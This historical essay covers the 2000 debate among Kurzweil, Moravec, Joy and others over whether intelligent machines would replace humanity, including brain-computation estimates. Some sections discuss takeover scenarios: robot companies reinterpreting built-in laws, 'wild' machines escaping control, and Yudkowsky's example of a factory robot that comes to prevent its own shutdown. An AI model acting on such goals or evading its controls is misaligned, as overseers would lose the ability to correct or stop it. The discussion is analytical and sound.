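# The 2000 debate among computer scientists over whether robots would replace humanity

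## The two books, the Wired essay and the Stanford symposium

In 1999 and 2000, a small group of computer scientists in the United States argued in public over whether intelligent machines would replace humanity during the twenty-first century. Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and Hans Moravec's *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, both published in 1999, set off the argument. Bill Joy answered them with a long essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. On April 1, 2000, Douglas Hofstadter brought all three men and five other speakers to Stanford University for a symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" In this debate, replacement could mean machines outcompeting people, people becoming dependent on machines, or people merging into them.

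Kurzweil was an inventor known for the first reading machine for the blind and for electronic keyboards. President Clinton gave him the National Medal of Technology in 1999 (*Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness*, Writings by Ray Kurzweil). Moravec was a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. As a student at Stanford, he had worked on the Stanford Cart, a camera-guided vehicle that took about five hours to cross thirty meters of a cluttered room in 1979. Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system before cofounding the computer maker Sun Microsystems, where he was chief scientist. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, built computer models of how people make analogies. He had won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book on how minds might arise from mindless parts.

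### Moore's law and the two books

Kurzweil and Moravec both started from Moore's law, the observation that the computing power a given sum of money buys doubles about every one to two years. The law describes what chip makers have achieved, and no principle of physics guarantees that it will continue. The exact doubling period makes a large difference over a few decades. Thirty years of doubling every two years multiplies computing power by about 33,000 (2 to the 15th power). Doubling every eighteen months multiplies it by about a million (2 to the 20th), and doubling every year by about a billion (2 to the 30th).

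Joy had seen the growth in computing power first-hand as a designer of microprocessors. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalled that until 1999 he had expected this growth to last only until about 2010, when circuits would begin to reach physical limits. Progress in molecular electronics, which uses single atoms and molecules in place of etched transistors, changed his mind. He now expected machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 by about 2030, which corresponds to a doubling every eighteen months.

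Kurzweil saw Moore's law as part of a much longer trend. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technological progress as a whole is exponential, and that when one technology reaches its limit another takes over. His example at Stanford was the transistor, which arrived just as engineers seemed to be running out of ways to improve the vacuum tube. He also predicted there that by 2050 a thousand dollars would buy a computer at least as powerful as all the human brains on earth combined. Both points come from notes by Craig Kaplan, an attendee, which a small website excerpted in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000). Kurzweil expected researchers to create a mind for such hardware by studying and imitating the brain, and eventually to copy the working pattern of a particular person's brain into a computer. The debaters called this last step either uploading or downloading.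 Joy understood the book as a utopia in which people come close to immortality by merging with robotic technology.

Moravec expected a similar future to arrive through the market for robots. Companies would sell simple machines for factories and homes, earn enough to improve them, and repeat this for decades. He measured progress in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and put the 1,000 MIPS then available to robot builders at about the level of a guppy. In his Stanford talk, transcribed in organism.earth's *will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, he described four generations of general-purpose robots. The first, perhaps as early as 2010, would be comparable to a lizard, and the second, about ten years later, to a mouse. The fourth would reason abstractly, and the whole development would take thirty or forty years. Moravec thought of such machines as humanity's "mind children",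 its descendants in a new form, and he did not expect humans to keep their position. According to the headline of an older magazine interview, preserved by Elon University, robots would match people in 2040 and later displace them.

Moravec told the Stanford audience that Kurzweil had already said nearly everything he would have said, but that they differed on how to build intelligent machines. Kurzweil wanted to reverse-engineer the brain, while Moravec wanted to start with robots that clean floors and gradually make them more capable.

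### Joy's essay

Joy dated his unease to a single conversation in the autumn of 1998, after he and Kurzweil had both spoken at Telecosm, a technology conference run by the writer George Gilder. Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument that he and Searle had begun on a panel. Kurzweil thought that people were going to become robots or fuse with them, and Searle replied that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such talk as science fiction, but he took it more seriously from Kurzweil, whose inventions he respected. He left with a partial preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

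One passage in Kurzweil's book troubled Joy more than the rest. It describes a society that gradually becomes so dependent on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Readers learn only on the next page that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's acts criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. He began showing the passage to friends and watching their reactions when they found out who had written it. At about the same time he came across Moravec's *Robot*, which he found surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument.

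Joy then flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Danny Hillis, a designer of parallel supercomputers whose knowledge of the physical and information sciences Joy respected more than anyone else's. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, which did not reassure Joy.

Joy's Wired essay concerns genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he abbreviated to GNR. He warned that their products could copy themselves and that a small group could misuse them without rare materials or large facilities, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He proposed "relinquishment", which meant no longer developing the technologies judged too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge to achieve this. Joy was alarmed because he accepted the technical forecasts in the two books. He wrote that the computers of 2030 would be "sufficient to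 implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec".

*The New York Times* covered the essay on the front page of its business section on Monday, 13 March 2000, and the magazine was on newsstands by the 16th. That day More (2000), in *Fwd: Ray Kurzweil debates Bill Joy on NPR*, forwarded an announcement from Kurzweil's company that the two men would appear together on National Public Radio on the 17th. The argument was therefore already under way when the Stanford audience gathered two weeks later.

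### The symposium of 1 April 2000

The symposium ran from 1 pm to 5:30 pm on Saturday, April 1, in a lecture room in Stanford's Science and Engineering Quad. Admission was free, and the organizers reserved the final third for audience participation. Seven Stanford groups sponsored it: the Symbolic Systems Program, the Center for the Study of Language and Information, the computer science department, the philosophy department, the Center for Computer-Assisted Research in the Humanities, Channel 51 and the business school's Futurist Club. Engelbart (2000), in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, forwarded the full announcement to colleagues three days beforehand. In it, the organizers conceded that the scenarios in the two books were "surrealistic, science-fiction-like, and often shocking", but insisted that the authors were not crackpots. They left readers to decide what to make of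 the date, and at least one commenter on the technology news site Slashdot suspected an April Fools' joke.

Besides Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy there were five speakers:

- John Holland, a professor at the University of Michigan, had invented genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions to a problem by selection and recombination.
- John Koza had extended that idea to whole computer programs, a method called genetic programming.
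- Ralph Merkle was a computer scientist who had turned to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules.
- Kevin Kelly was an editor at *Wired* and the author of *Out of Control*.
- Frank Drake, a radio astronomer, headed the SETI Institute, which searches for signals from extraterrestrial civilizations.

Six of the eight panelists came from computing in a broad sense. Because Kelly and Drake did not, the panel is not purely a sample of what computer scientists thought.

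The list of main speakers changed as the symposium approached. In a mailing-list post on 19 March, Jones (2000) quoted a notice for a "Kurzweil/Moravec Symposium". On 25 March, Slashdot's *Spiritual Robots Symposium* named Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy. Two days later, *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?* (Powers, 2000) listed four "primary speakers", adding Holland. The full announcement lists four primary speakers and four panel members, but the text below the list refers to "three main speakers and five additional panelists". The organizers probably moved Holland up from the panel without correcting the text. The distinction made little difference on the day, since all eight gave talks before the general discussion.

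Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), written by an attendee, estimates an overflow crowd of 700 to 800 and describes the symposium as the second in an impromptu sequence. The first was a smaller meeting on the same theme that Hofstadter had organized at Indiana University in 1999. He had also run a series on computers and creativity at Stanford in 1997. A Stanford University news page describes its largest meeting, which was on musical composition and in particular a program by David Cope that imitates composers' styles. Hofstadter cited Cope's work in his opening remarks in 2000 as a sign of how far artificial intelligence had come. He then distinguished a "High IQ" route to the destruction of the planet, in which intelligent machines take over, from a "Low IQ" route, in which tiny self-copying machines consume the living world and leave what the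 debaters called gray goo.

Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked the deck when choosing the panel. One listener thought he meant that he had excluded opponents of technology, but Linksvayer (2000), in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, clarified that he had left out people who believe, as Searle does, that intelligence requires a biological brain. The Ceptual Institute attendee also understood that the day was not meant for debating whether a machine could be conscious. Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* noted that no panelist doubted that intelligent machines were eventually possible, and that Hofstadter himself attributed this partly to his choice of panel. Their agreement is therefore no evidence about opinion in the field at large. Their disagreements are more informative because they arose among people who already accepted that machines could think. Linksvayer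 counted two, over how soon machine intelligence would come and over whether to give up dangerous technologies.

### The surviving record

No complete published transcript of the symposium appears to exist. Steven (2000) reported on the eve of the event that the organizers planned to videotape it but not broadcast it, and that their contact, Chris Callison-Burch, was offering the tape to anyone who would digitize and host it. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, webcast the recording on its TechNetCast service. Tripathi (2000), in *spiritual robots replace us?*, announced instalments between 20 and 29 June 2000 and videotapes for sale from the Stanford Channel. A notice of the webcast survives in Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, but the webcast itself may no longer be available.

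That leaves the transcript of Moravec's talk, Kelly's own text of his answer, and the notes of people in the audience. On the whole, the notes are good evidence of which side a speaker took, but weak evidence of numbers or exact words. The Ceptual Institute attendee has Moravec saying that computers stood at 10 MIPS and had to reach 1,000 or better to mimic living things. In the transcript, Moravec says that 1,000 MIPS had already arrived and was equivalent to a small fish, and Kaplan's notes agree. The attendee also puts Holland's talk between Joy's and Moravec's, but Moravec's opening words are plainly a reply to Joy as the speaker just before him. Linksvayer remembered Kelly's verdict on the title question as "NO WAY", but admitted that he had drifted off from thirst for part of that talk. In The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Kelly writes more mildly that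 replacement "seems unlikely", though he posted that text on his blog later and may have revised it.

On the day of the symposium, Hofstadter told the Ceptual Institute attendee that he had heard nothing new of the kind he had hoped for. Soon afterwards he set out his own reservations in a paper, "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity", which a blogger mentions in *Is the singularity near?* (2006).

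### The argument in four premises

None of the debaters laid the case for replacement out as a formal argument, but the books, the essay and the talks contain one with four premises:

1. Computers will match the processing power of the human brain within a few decades.
2. Once they do, machines with human and then greater than human intelligence will follow.
3. Such machines will displace people or absorb them.
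4. Nobody can stop this from happening.

If all four premises hold, and the first three come true soon enough, the answer to Hofstadter's question is yes. The argument fails if any premise is false, so it is weaker than the individual premises may make it look. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only about 41 percent.

The speakers disagreed about different premises. The first met the least resistance, and the Slashdot contributor heard no panelist predict that Moore's law would stop holding. Holland doubted the second because he thought people understood intelligence too poorly for faster machines to achieve much without better theory. Kelly accepted that there would be many kinds of artificial mind but rejected the third premise, arguing that new species mostly find new niches and seldom take over old ones. Joy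 accepted enough of the first three to be frightened, and his proposal of relinquishment makes sense only if the fourth is false. Moravec defended the fourth. He put the possibility of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero" because they need no special materials and every company that improves them a little benefits.

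## Three ways machines might replace people: competition, dependence and merger

Competition, dependence and merger are different ways machines might replace humanity. Each rests on its own assumptions, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

### Competition

Moravec based his argument about competition on the history of mammals. In a passage of *Robot* that Joy reprinted in *Wired*, he described South America before the Isthmus of Panama rose, when its marsupials included equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. Placental mammals then crossed the new land bridge from the north. Their metabolisms, nervous systems and reproduction worked slightly better, and by Moravec's account they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He expected superior robots to do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robot companies would compete for matter, energy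 and space, pushing prices so high that people could no longer afford to live.

The robots in this argument need no hostility toward people. It does need four assumptions:

- Robots and people need some of the same scarce things.
- Robot companies can earn more from those things than people can, and so can pay more for them.
- Price alone decides who gets them.
- Most people have no income except wages, and robots do their work more cheaply.

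Suppose a hectare of farmland grows food for which people can pay $5,000 a year, and a robot company could earn $50,000 a year by covering it with solar panels. The landowner will lease it to the company. One lease harms nobody, but if companies want most of the land, food becomes scarce and its price rises just as wages fall. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, people and robots can both gain from trade even if robots do every job better, because robots still do best to concentrate on the work where their lead is largest. But these gains do not guarantee that people's wages will buy enough food.

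The fossil record supports Moravec less well than he supposed. Many of the South American mammals that died out were themselves placentals. The large predators related to marsupials were already declining before northern cats and dogs arrived, and more than a hundred species of opossum still live in the Americas. Members of a futurist mailing list discussed such survivors in May 2000, while discussing another Moravec article. Finney (2000), in *Re: Moravec article available*, pointed out that some species have hardly changed in hundreds of millions of years, so beings that refuse to adapt might find a niche and stagnate there instead of perishing. The economist Robin Hanson answered that a safe niche is possible but unlikely, because few species that old have survived.

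Unlike rival mammals, which eat the same plants and prey, robots and people would at first need rather different things. Robots need no food or air, and Moravec expected robot companies to move to places too hot, cold, dry or poisonous for people, and later into space, where sunlight is plentiful and the vacuum suits electronics. But robots and people would both still need energy and land, and an industry that kept growing would eventually need the places where people live.

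In 2000, machines also still depended on people. In a reply to Joy printed in *Wired*'s *Rants & Raves*, a corporate lawyer named Michael Lyons imagined a virus that killed everyone on earth. He wrote that biological evolution would continue, but the "evolution" of computers would stop at once because computers could not yet evolve on their own. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had predicted that machines would take over once they could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, and that human DNA would then be "out of a job".

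A more serious problem with the analogy is that the robots, unlike the northern mammals, would have owners. Moravec addressed this in a 1993 essay, *The Age of Robots*. The fifth chapter of *Robot* has the same title, according to his *Supplemental commentary for ROBOT*. He noted that a machine can take a worker's job, but stockholders keep collecting dividends until they sell. Full automation would therefore enrich a minority of owners, and everyone else would have to live by selling them services. Moravec compared this to feudal society, with robots in place of serfs and capital in place of land.

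The essay also describes a different economic failure from the one in *Robot*. Robots would make goods very cheaply but would not buy them. Money would pile up in the robot industries, and in what Moravec called the "ridiculous extreme", their warehouses would fill with essential goods that people could not buy. In *Robot*, necessities become expensive because robot companies compete for the same raw materials in order to grow. Prices differ between the two accounts, but in both, people without wages would have no income. If that is the problem, who receives the profits matters at least as much as how intelligent the robots are.

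### Moravec's safeguards

Moravec did not think people had to accept this outcome in the near term. No country has a completely free market, and governments could tax the robot industries to support human populations "in high style", he wrote in *Robot*. He preferred to do this through the American social security system, which pays pensions from current workers' contributions. Congress could add money from corporate taxes and gradually lower the retirement age toward birth. He also mentioned a proposal by James Albus, who headed the automation division of the National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industries.

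He expected people to enjoy this life. He pointed to Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money had paid for foreign labor and most citizens seemed content, and to prosperous, conservative Switzerland. He added that hunter-gatherers in a good climate could feed themselves for several days with an afternoon of fishing or picking berries. In his view, constant hard work was a recent burden, and people would lose little by giving it up.

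The taxes would last only as long as people controlled the government, so Moravec wanted to deny robots the vote. In *Robot*, he called it a "matter of life and death to humans" that robots have no say over the laws that govern and tax them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted this passage in a February 1999 discussion, preserved in Yudkowsky (1999), *Re: FAQ Additions*. Moravec thought keeping robots subordinate would require no cruelty, because engineers could build robots that enjoy serving. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) compared them to the worker castes of social insects.

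Moravec also proposed controls inside the machines. A fully automated company, like one of his advanced robots, would have powerful modules that reason, simulate possible actions and plan. Much simpler "conditioning modules" would score the outcomes as good or bad and so determine what the company wanted. Lawmakers could therefore require engineers to write the law into the scoring. He suggested including perhaps the whole body of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust rules, and using weights to settle conflicts among the rules. A company built this way would have no desire to cheat. This is what he meant in *Robot* by laws requiring the robot industries to be "nice".

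Moravec's model was the three laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction. A robot must not harm a human being, must obey people unless obedience would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either duty. Roger Clarke, an information-systems scholar, observed that these laws appear to guarantee human dominion over robots. In many of Asimov's plots, however, the laws produce behavior that nobody intended. Moravec likewise wrote that robot companies might find "creative interpretations" of their laws, and that engineers would need a period of tuning to make the machines follow the intended spirit.

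Tuning would not catch everything, so Moravec added further protections. "Police" clauses would require law-abiding companies to act together against a rogue, by refusing it services or by force. Antitrust clauses would require any company that grew too large to split into competitors. The science fiction writer Charles Platt, who questioned him about this scheme for *Wired* in 1995, objected in *Superhumanism* that the police clauses were a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first set, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how well people designed the machines and their laws, and he called that design work the most important thing humanity would ever do.

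Moravec expected high taxes on large and dangerous facilities to drive robot companies into space, where they could do the research they needed to win customers on Earth. A research division on an asteroid would keep obeying its parent company. But if the parent went bankrupt, the division would have no customers, no taxes to pay and no human voters to answer to. It would redesign itself as it liked, and its built-in laws would gradually lose their importance. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". He told Platt that these machines would use up nearby materials and sunlight and then expand toward Earth, and said, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions."

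The police clauses offer little protection at this point. Moravec suggested expanding them into a planetary defense, but he also predicted that machines in space would develop faster than the "tame" economy on Earth. The defenders would therefore fall further and further behind the machines they were meant to stop.

Moravec gave a reason to expect some decency from machines outside human control. He argued that intelligences that live for a very long time and remember billions of others would value a good reputation, since cheats would find few partners. This is a plausible reason for machines to deal honestly with one another, but a much weaker one for them to support people who have nothing to trade. In the same essay, he called Darwinian selection the "final arbiter" and thought that something faster might routinely absorb humans who stayed on Earth too long before converting themselves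 into machines.

By Moravec's own reasoning, the safeguards would only delay humanity's replacement, and he seems to have wanted no more than that. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, he wrote that people could induce "tame" superintelligences to support them "for a while", but that the future belonged to the "wild" ones. He regarded the machines as humanity's mind children, so he thought people should eventually give way to them.

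### Dependence

The argument that machines might replace people through dependence came from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a former mathematics professor whose bombing campaign lasted 17 years. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* jointly published his manifesto against industrial society in 1995, hoping to end the attacks.

Critics had faulted Kurzweil's first book for neglecting the dangers of technology, and he decided to give those dangers more space in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where he quoted part of the manifesto by the bomber Theodore Kaczynski. In one of the book's conversations with an imaginary reader called Molly, reproduced on the blog kottke.org, Kurzweil says he is glad Kaczynski is behind bars and that Kaczynski's tactics deserve condemnation.

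In the passage, Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. Machines would then do all the work, and people would either let the machines make their own decisions or keep control over them.

Kaczynski did not claim to know how machines would behave if they made their own decisions. He also denied that people would deliberately hand over power or that machines would seize it. He expected a drift:

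1. Society and its problems become more complicated, and machines become more intelligent.
2. People let machines make more of the decisions because the results are better.
3. The decisions that keep society running become too complicated for people to make.
4. People depend on the machines too heavily to turn them off.

If people kept control instead, an ordinary person might still run a private car or computer, but a tiny elite would run the large systems and no longer need anyone else's labor. A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest of humanity, and a more humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until the rest died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would look after everyone, supply wholesome hobbies and treat the dissatisfied as patients. Kaczynski thought people in this last society might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals.

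Joy felt that he might easily have been Kaczynski's next target, but he thought calling him a Luddite did not answer his argument. He recognized a familiar problem in the passage, that of unintended consequences. Doctors had overused antibiotics and bred resistant bacteria, and campaigns against malaria had produced mosquitoes resistant to DDT. In both cases people had changed a complex system and could not predict how its parts would respond. Joy had spent his career trying to make software reliable, and he thought designers tended to overestimate their abilities.

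People could gradually come to depend on machines without the competition for land and energy that Moravec described, because each decision to rely on a machine can be sensible when a person makes it. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* include several steps toward such dependence. Most business transactions involve a simulated person, and often no human takes part because one customer's automated assistant deals directly with another's. Automated driving systems are ready to take over from human drivers. Kurzweil also mentions "an undercurrent of concern" about the influence of machine intelligence.

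People can, however, keep control of a system they cannot switch off. No country could shut down its electricity grid or its mechanized farms without many deaths, yet engineers still repair them and governments still change how they run. Amy Larkin, a producer who wrote to Wired, thought people had already surrendered their air, land and water to the automobile. Cars show how thoroughly a society can arrange itself around a machine, but people can still understand traffic and change its rules. Kaczynski's conclusion therefore depends mostly on his claim that the decisions will become too difficult for people to make. Even then, people might judge machines by their results, get advice from several competing machines or keep simpler systems in reserve. These precautions take time and money, so companies under competitive pressure would be tempted to skip them.

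Kaczynski also left a gap in his account of human control. He went directly from human control to control by a tiny elite, leaving out the voters on whom Moravec relied. Yet Moravec's comfortable retirement looks much like Kaczynski's society of good shepherds. In both, machines do all the work, and people live on support they do not earn and fill their days with pastimes. Moravec saw this as a return to the easy life of hunter-gatherers, while Kaczynski saw it as captivity. The similarities between the two accounts help explain why Joy found Moravec's book so supportive of the Kaczynski passage.

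Recent writers have combined the worries about competition and dependence. Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, organizations that still rely on people lose ground to those that do not, and people's influence through work, spending and votes weakens at the same time. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this to states that live on oil revenue and so have little reason to invest in their citizens. Moravec had used oil states as a hopeful example. The newer arguments point to a weakness in his plan. He relied on voters to maintain the taxes without asking how much their power had depended on other people needing their work.

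### Merger

Kurzweil expected people and machines to stop being separate groups. If that happened, the machines would have no rival population to displace, and the conflict Moravec described would not arise.

In Kurzweil's forecasts, the change comes gradually, through products that people want. By 2019, glasses and contact lenses project images onto the retina, many deaf people use cochlear implants, and a small share of blind people have implants in the retina or brain. By 2099, there is no clear distinction between humans and computers, and far more people exist as software than in biological bodies. Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told Joy that people would get used to such changes. Joy had read Hillis's remark in Kurzweil's book that he was as fond of his body as anyone, but would accept one of silicon if it let him live to 200.

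Merger removes the conflict only if the resulting beings are still human in a sense that matters and nearly everyone joins at roughly the same pace. Joy doubted that the first condition would be met, and it depends on what uploading would preserve. Kurzweil's forecast for 2099 suggests that not everyone would join. In that forecast, some people still think with biological neurons, and those among them without neural implants cannot take a meaningful part in conversations with people who have them. Such a minority would face a competitor much like the one in Moravec's argument, but with human ancestors.

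Moravec feared that people who became expandable robots, with no built-in laws, might "routinely trample the planet", deliberately or by accident. Because a ban might only lead people to convert in secret, he suggested letting people on Earth improve their biology within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up legal standing as a human being, including the vote, the subsidized income and the right to live on Earth. In return they would receive enough money to set up a home in space and complete freedom there. Moravec expected powerful, unsupervised beings to end human life on Earth, and merger would be another source of them.

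Kurzweil was not certain of a good outcome either. Joy quoted him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" and warning that people had always accused him of optimism.

The historian George Dyson offered another version of merger. Joy had quoted his book *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), in which Dyson suspects that nature is on the side of the machines. In a letter published in Wired, Dyson replied that the main thing wrong with Joy's article was its title. He wrote that people were not facing replacement because "we are being incorporated into a machine". He thought this machine was too big, too different and perhaps too intelligent for people to fathom, but he believed the future would need people more than ever. He also thought many of Kaczynski's fears had already come true, and he expected many of Kurzweil's hopes to go unfulfilled.

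In Kurzweil's version, individuals choose to merge with machines by accepting implants, and they gain long life from it. In Dyson's, they become parts of a larger system just by living and working in it, and gain no long life. This is close to Kaczynski's dependence, except that here the machine depends on people too. Dyson does not explain in his short letter why this mutual dependence should last. His claim was consistent with the facts in 2000, when every large computer system needed people to build, repair and use it. If machines learned to do all of that work themselves, the reason for thinking that the future needs people would disappear, and Dyson's position would become the same as Kaczynski's.

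### Hofstadter's two routes and the question of goals

At Stanford, Hofstadter distinguished a "High IQ" route to destruction, through intelligent machines, from a "Low IQ" route, through gray goo. Only the first depends on progress in artificial intelligence, so someone who doubts that machines will ever think has a reason to dismiss that route but not the other. Gray goo would also leave nothing that anyone at the symposium would have called a successor to humanity. The drift into dependence that Kaczynski described fits neither route well, because it requires intelligent machines but no act of destruction.

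Much depends on what goals intelligent machines have and on who or what sets them, but the main participants said little about this. Kaczynski declined to guess how machines would behave. Kurzweil had little need to address the question, since people who become machines would bring their own goals with them. Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, assumed that intelligent machines would learn human skills and "share our goals and values". The closest thing to a proposal in Craig Kaplan's notes on the symposium, published by the Ceptual Institute, was Kevin Kelly's suggestion that people might aim to train their technology to be good citizens, much as parents raise children they will eventually have to let go.

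Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then writing about how to design artificial minds, objected to Moravec's conditioning modules. According to the passage that Bostrom quoted, every nuance of a robot's motivation is "a design choice". Yudkowsky replied that "interim goals", which a system adopts because they help with another goal, could arise on their own, and that Moravec had probably not considered this and would have taken no precautions. A robot built only to keep a factory running, for example, might work out that it needs more electricity and must prevent anyone from switching it off. No designer would have chosen those aims, and they could bring the robot into conflict with people even if its original purpose was harmless.

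Members of the same mailing list argued that July about whether built-in laws could work at all. Billy Brown thought this sort of mind control would succeed only on "something that is less intelligent than you are". Chris Fedeli disliked Brown's description of such laws as coercion. *Robots in Social Positions* (Fedeli, 1999) argues that all law is coercion. Robert Bradbury also rejected Brown's claim, citing the chess computer Deep Blue, a theorem-proving program and a program that drove a car as software that was beginning to approach human intelligence. Yudkowsky questioned the comparison because these programs had no self-awareness. They were also poor evidence because each was skilled at a single task, and none could understand the controls its designers had placed on it, let alone look for a way around them.

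## Whether computers would match the brain's processing power by about 2030

The forecasts made around 2000 that machines would compete with people, make them dependent or merge with them all began with hardware. Predicting when a computer would match the brain requires a figure for the brain's processing power, which nobody can measure directly because a brain does not carry out a list of instructions. Moravec estimated how much computing a program would need to do the brain's work, while Kurzweil counted the signals passing through the brain's connections and got a figure 200 times as high.

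### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understood fairly well what it does, and people who worked on robot vision, as he did, had written programs that do something similar. The retina checks about a million points of an image for edges and movement, roughly ten times a second. His calculation has four steps:

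1. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
2. A million detections ten times a second therefore take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
4. Matching the whole brain therefore takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec's December 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* used weight instead of volume to estimate the brain's processing power. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much as the retina's 0.02 grams of image-processing circuitry, which gives 75 million MIPS. He rounded this up to 100 million.

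The estimate works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec conceded that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He assumed instead that efficient programs would reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together. He also estimated that the computer would need 100 million megabytes of memory, or one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons.

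Moravec tested the figure for the brain's processing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, and a third might have sounded plausible too if Deep Blue had needed ten times the speed to win.

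Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing power had already risen a hundredfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in 1974 he had compared switching operations in brains and computers and arrived at 10^12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s he instead scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10^13. For *Robot* he scaled up by volume, since neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

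*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998) raised the choice between volume and neuron count. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, doubted that the retina, a thin, specialized sheet of tissue, could stand for the whole brain. He noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. That ratio gives only 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which makes Moravec's figure too large, although Sandberg concluded that it might be too small.

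Sandberg then made his own estimate from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He divided it into about 100 million columns of neurons with 10^14 links between them. Assuming 100 signals per link per second and one instruction per signal, he calculated 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so computation per unit of volume should vary less than computation per neuron. He also rejected counting signals, saying that what matters is the final computation, "not the fuss in doing it".

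### Kurzweil's estimate from connections

Kurzweil did count signals. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per connection per second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

Kurzweil's estimate allows 200,000 calculations per second for each neuron, against Moravec's 1,000 instructions. Kurzweil treated every connection as always active and every signal as a calculation that a machine must repeat. Moravec assumed that a programmer who knows what a piece of tissue does can find a shorter way to get the same result. Each method suited the way its author expected to proceed, Kurzweil by copying the brain and Moravec by building a robot with similar abilities.

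Ralph Merkle, who also spoke at the Stanford symposium, had tried to estimate the limits of the brain's processing power from its energy use. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) proposed counting operations at synapses. Sandberg summarizes the calculation in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. A nerve signal jumps along its fiber between gaps in the insulation, and each jump uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules, so a brain with 10 watts available could make 2 × 10^15 jumps a second. Merkle's final range was 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second, which includes Moravec's figure but reaches only half of Kurzweil's.

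Later research has not settled the question, but both estimates still look reasonable. Joseph Carlsmith, who studied it for the foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. He thought 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. That is ten times Moravec's figure and a twentieth of Kurzweil's.

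### From brainpower to dates

Kurzweil thought errors of this size hardly mattered. When the critic Edward Rothstein suggested, in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil supposed, he answered that being wrong by a factor of a thousand would mean a delay of nine years, a factor of a million 17 years, and a factor of a billion 26. The delays are this short because he expected computing power to double at least once a year, and slower doubling would lengthen them.

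The table below gives the year computers would reach each target, starting from the 1,000 MIPS that high-end desktop computers had reached by 2000. One of Kurzweil's calculations is counted as one instruction.

| Target | Increase needed | Doublings | Every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec: 10^14 per second | 100,000 | 16.6 | 2017 | 2025 | 2033 |
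| Joy: a million times a PC of 2000 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10^16 per second | 20,000,000 | 24.3 | 2024 | 2036 | 2049 |

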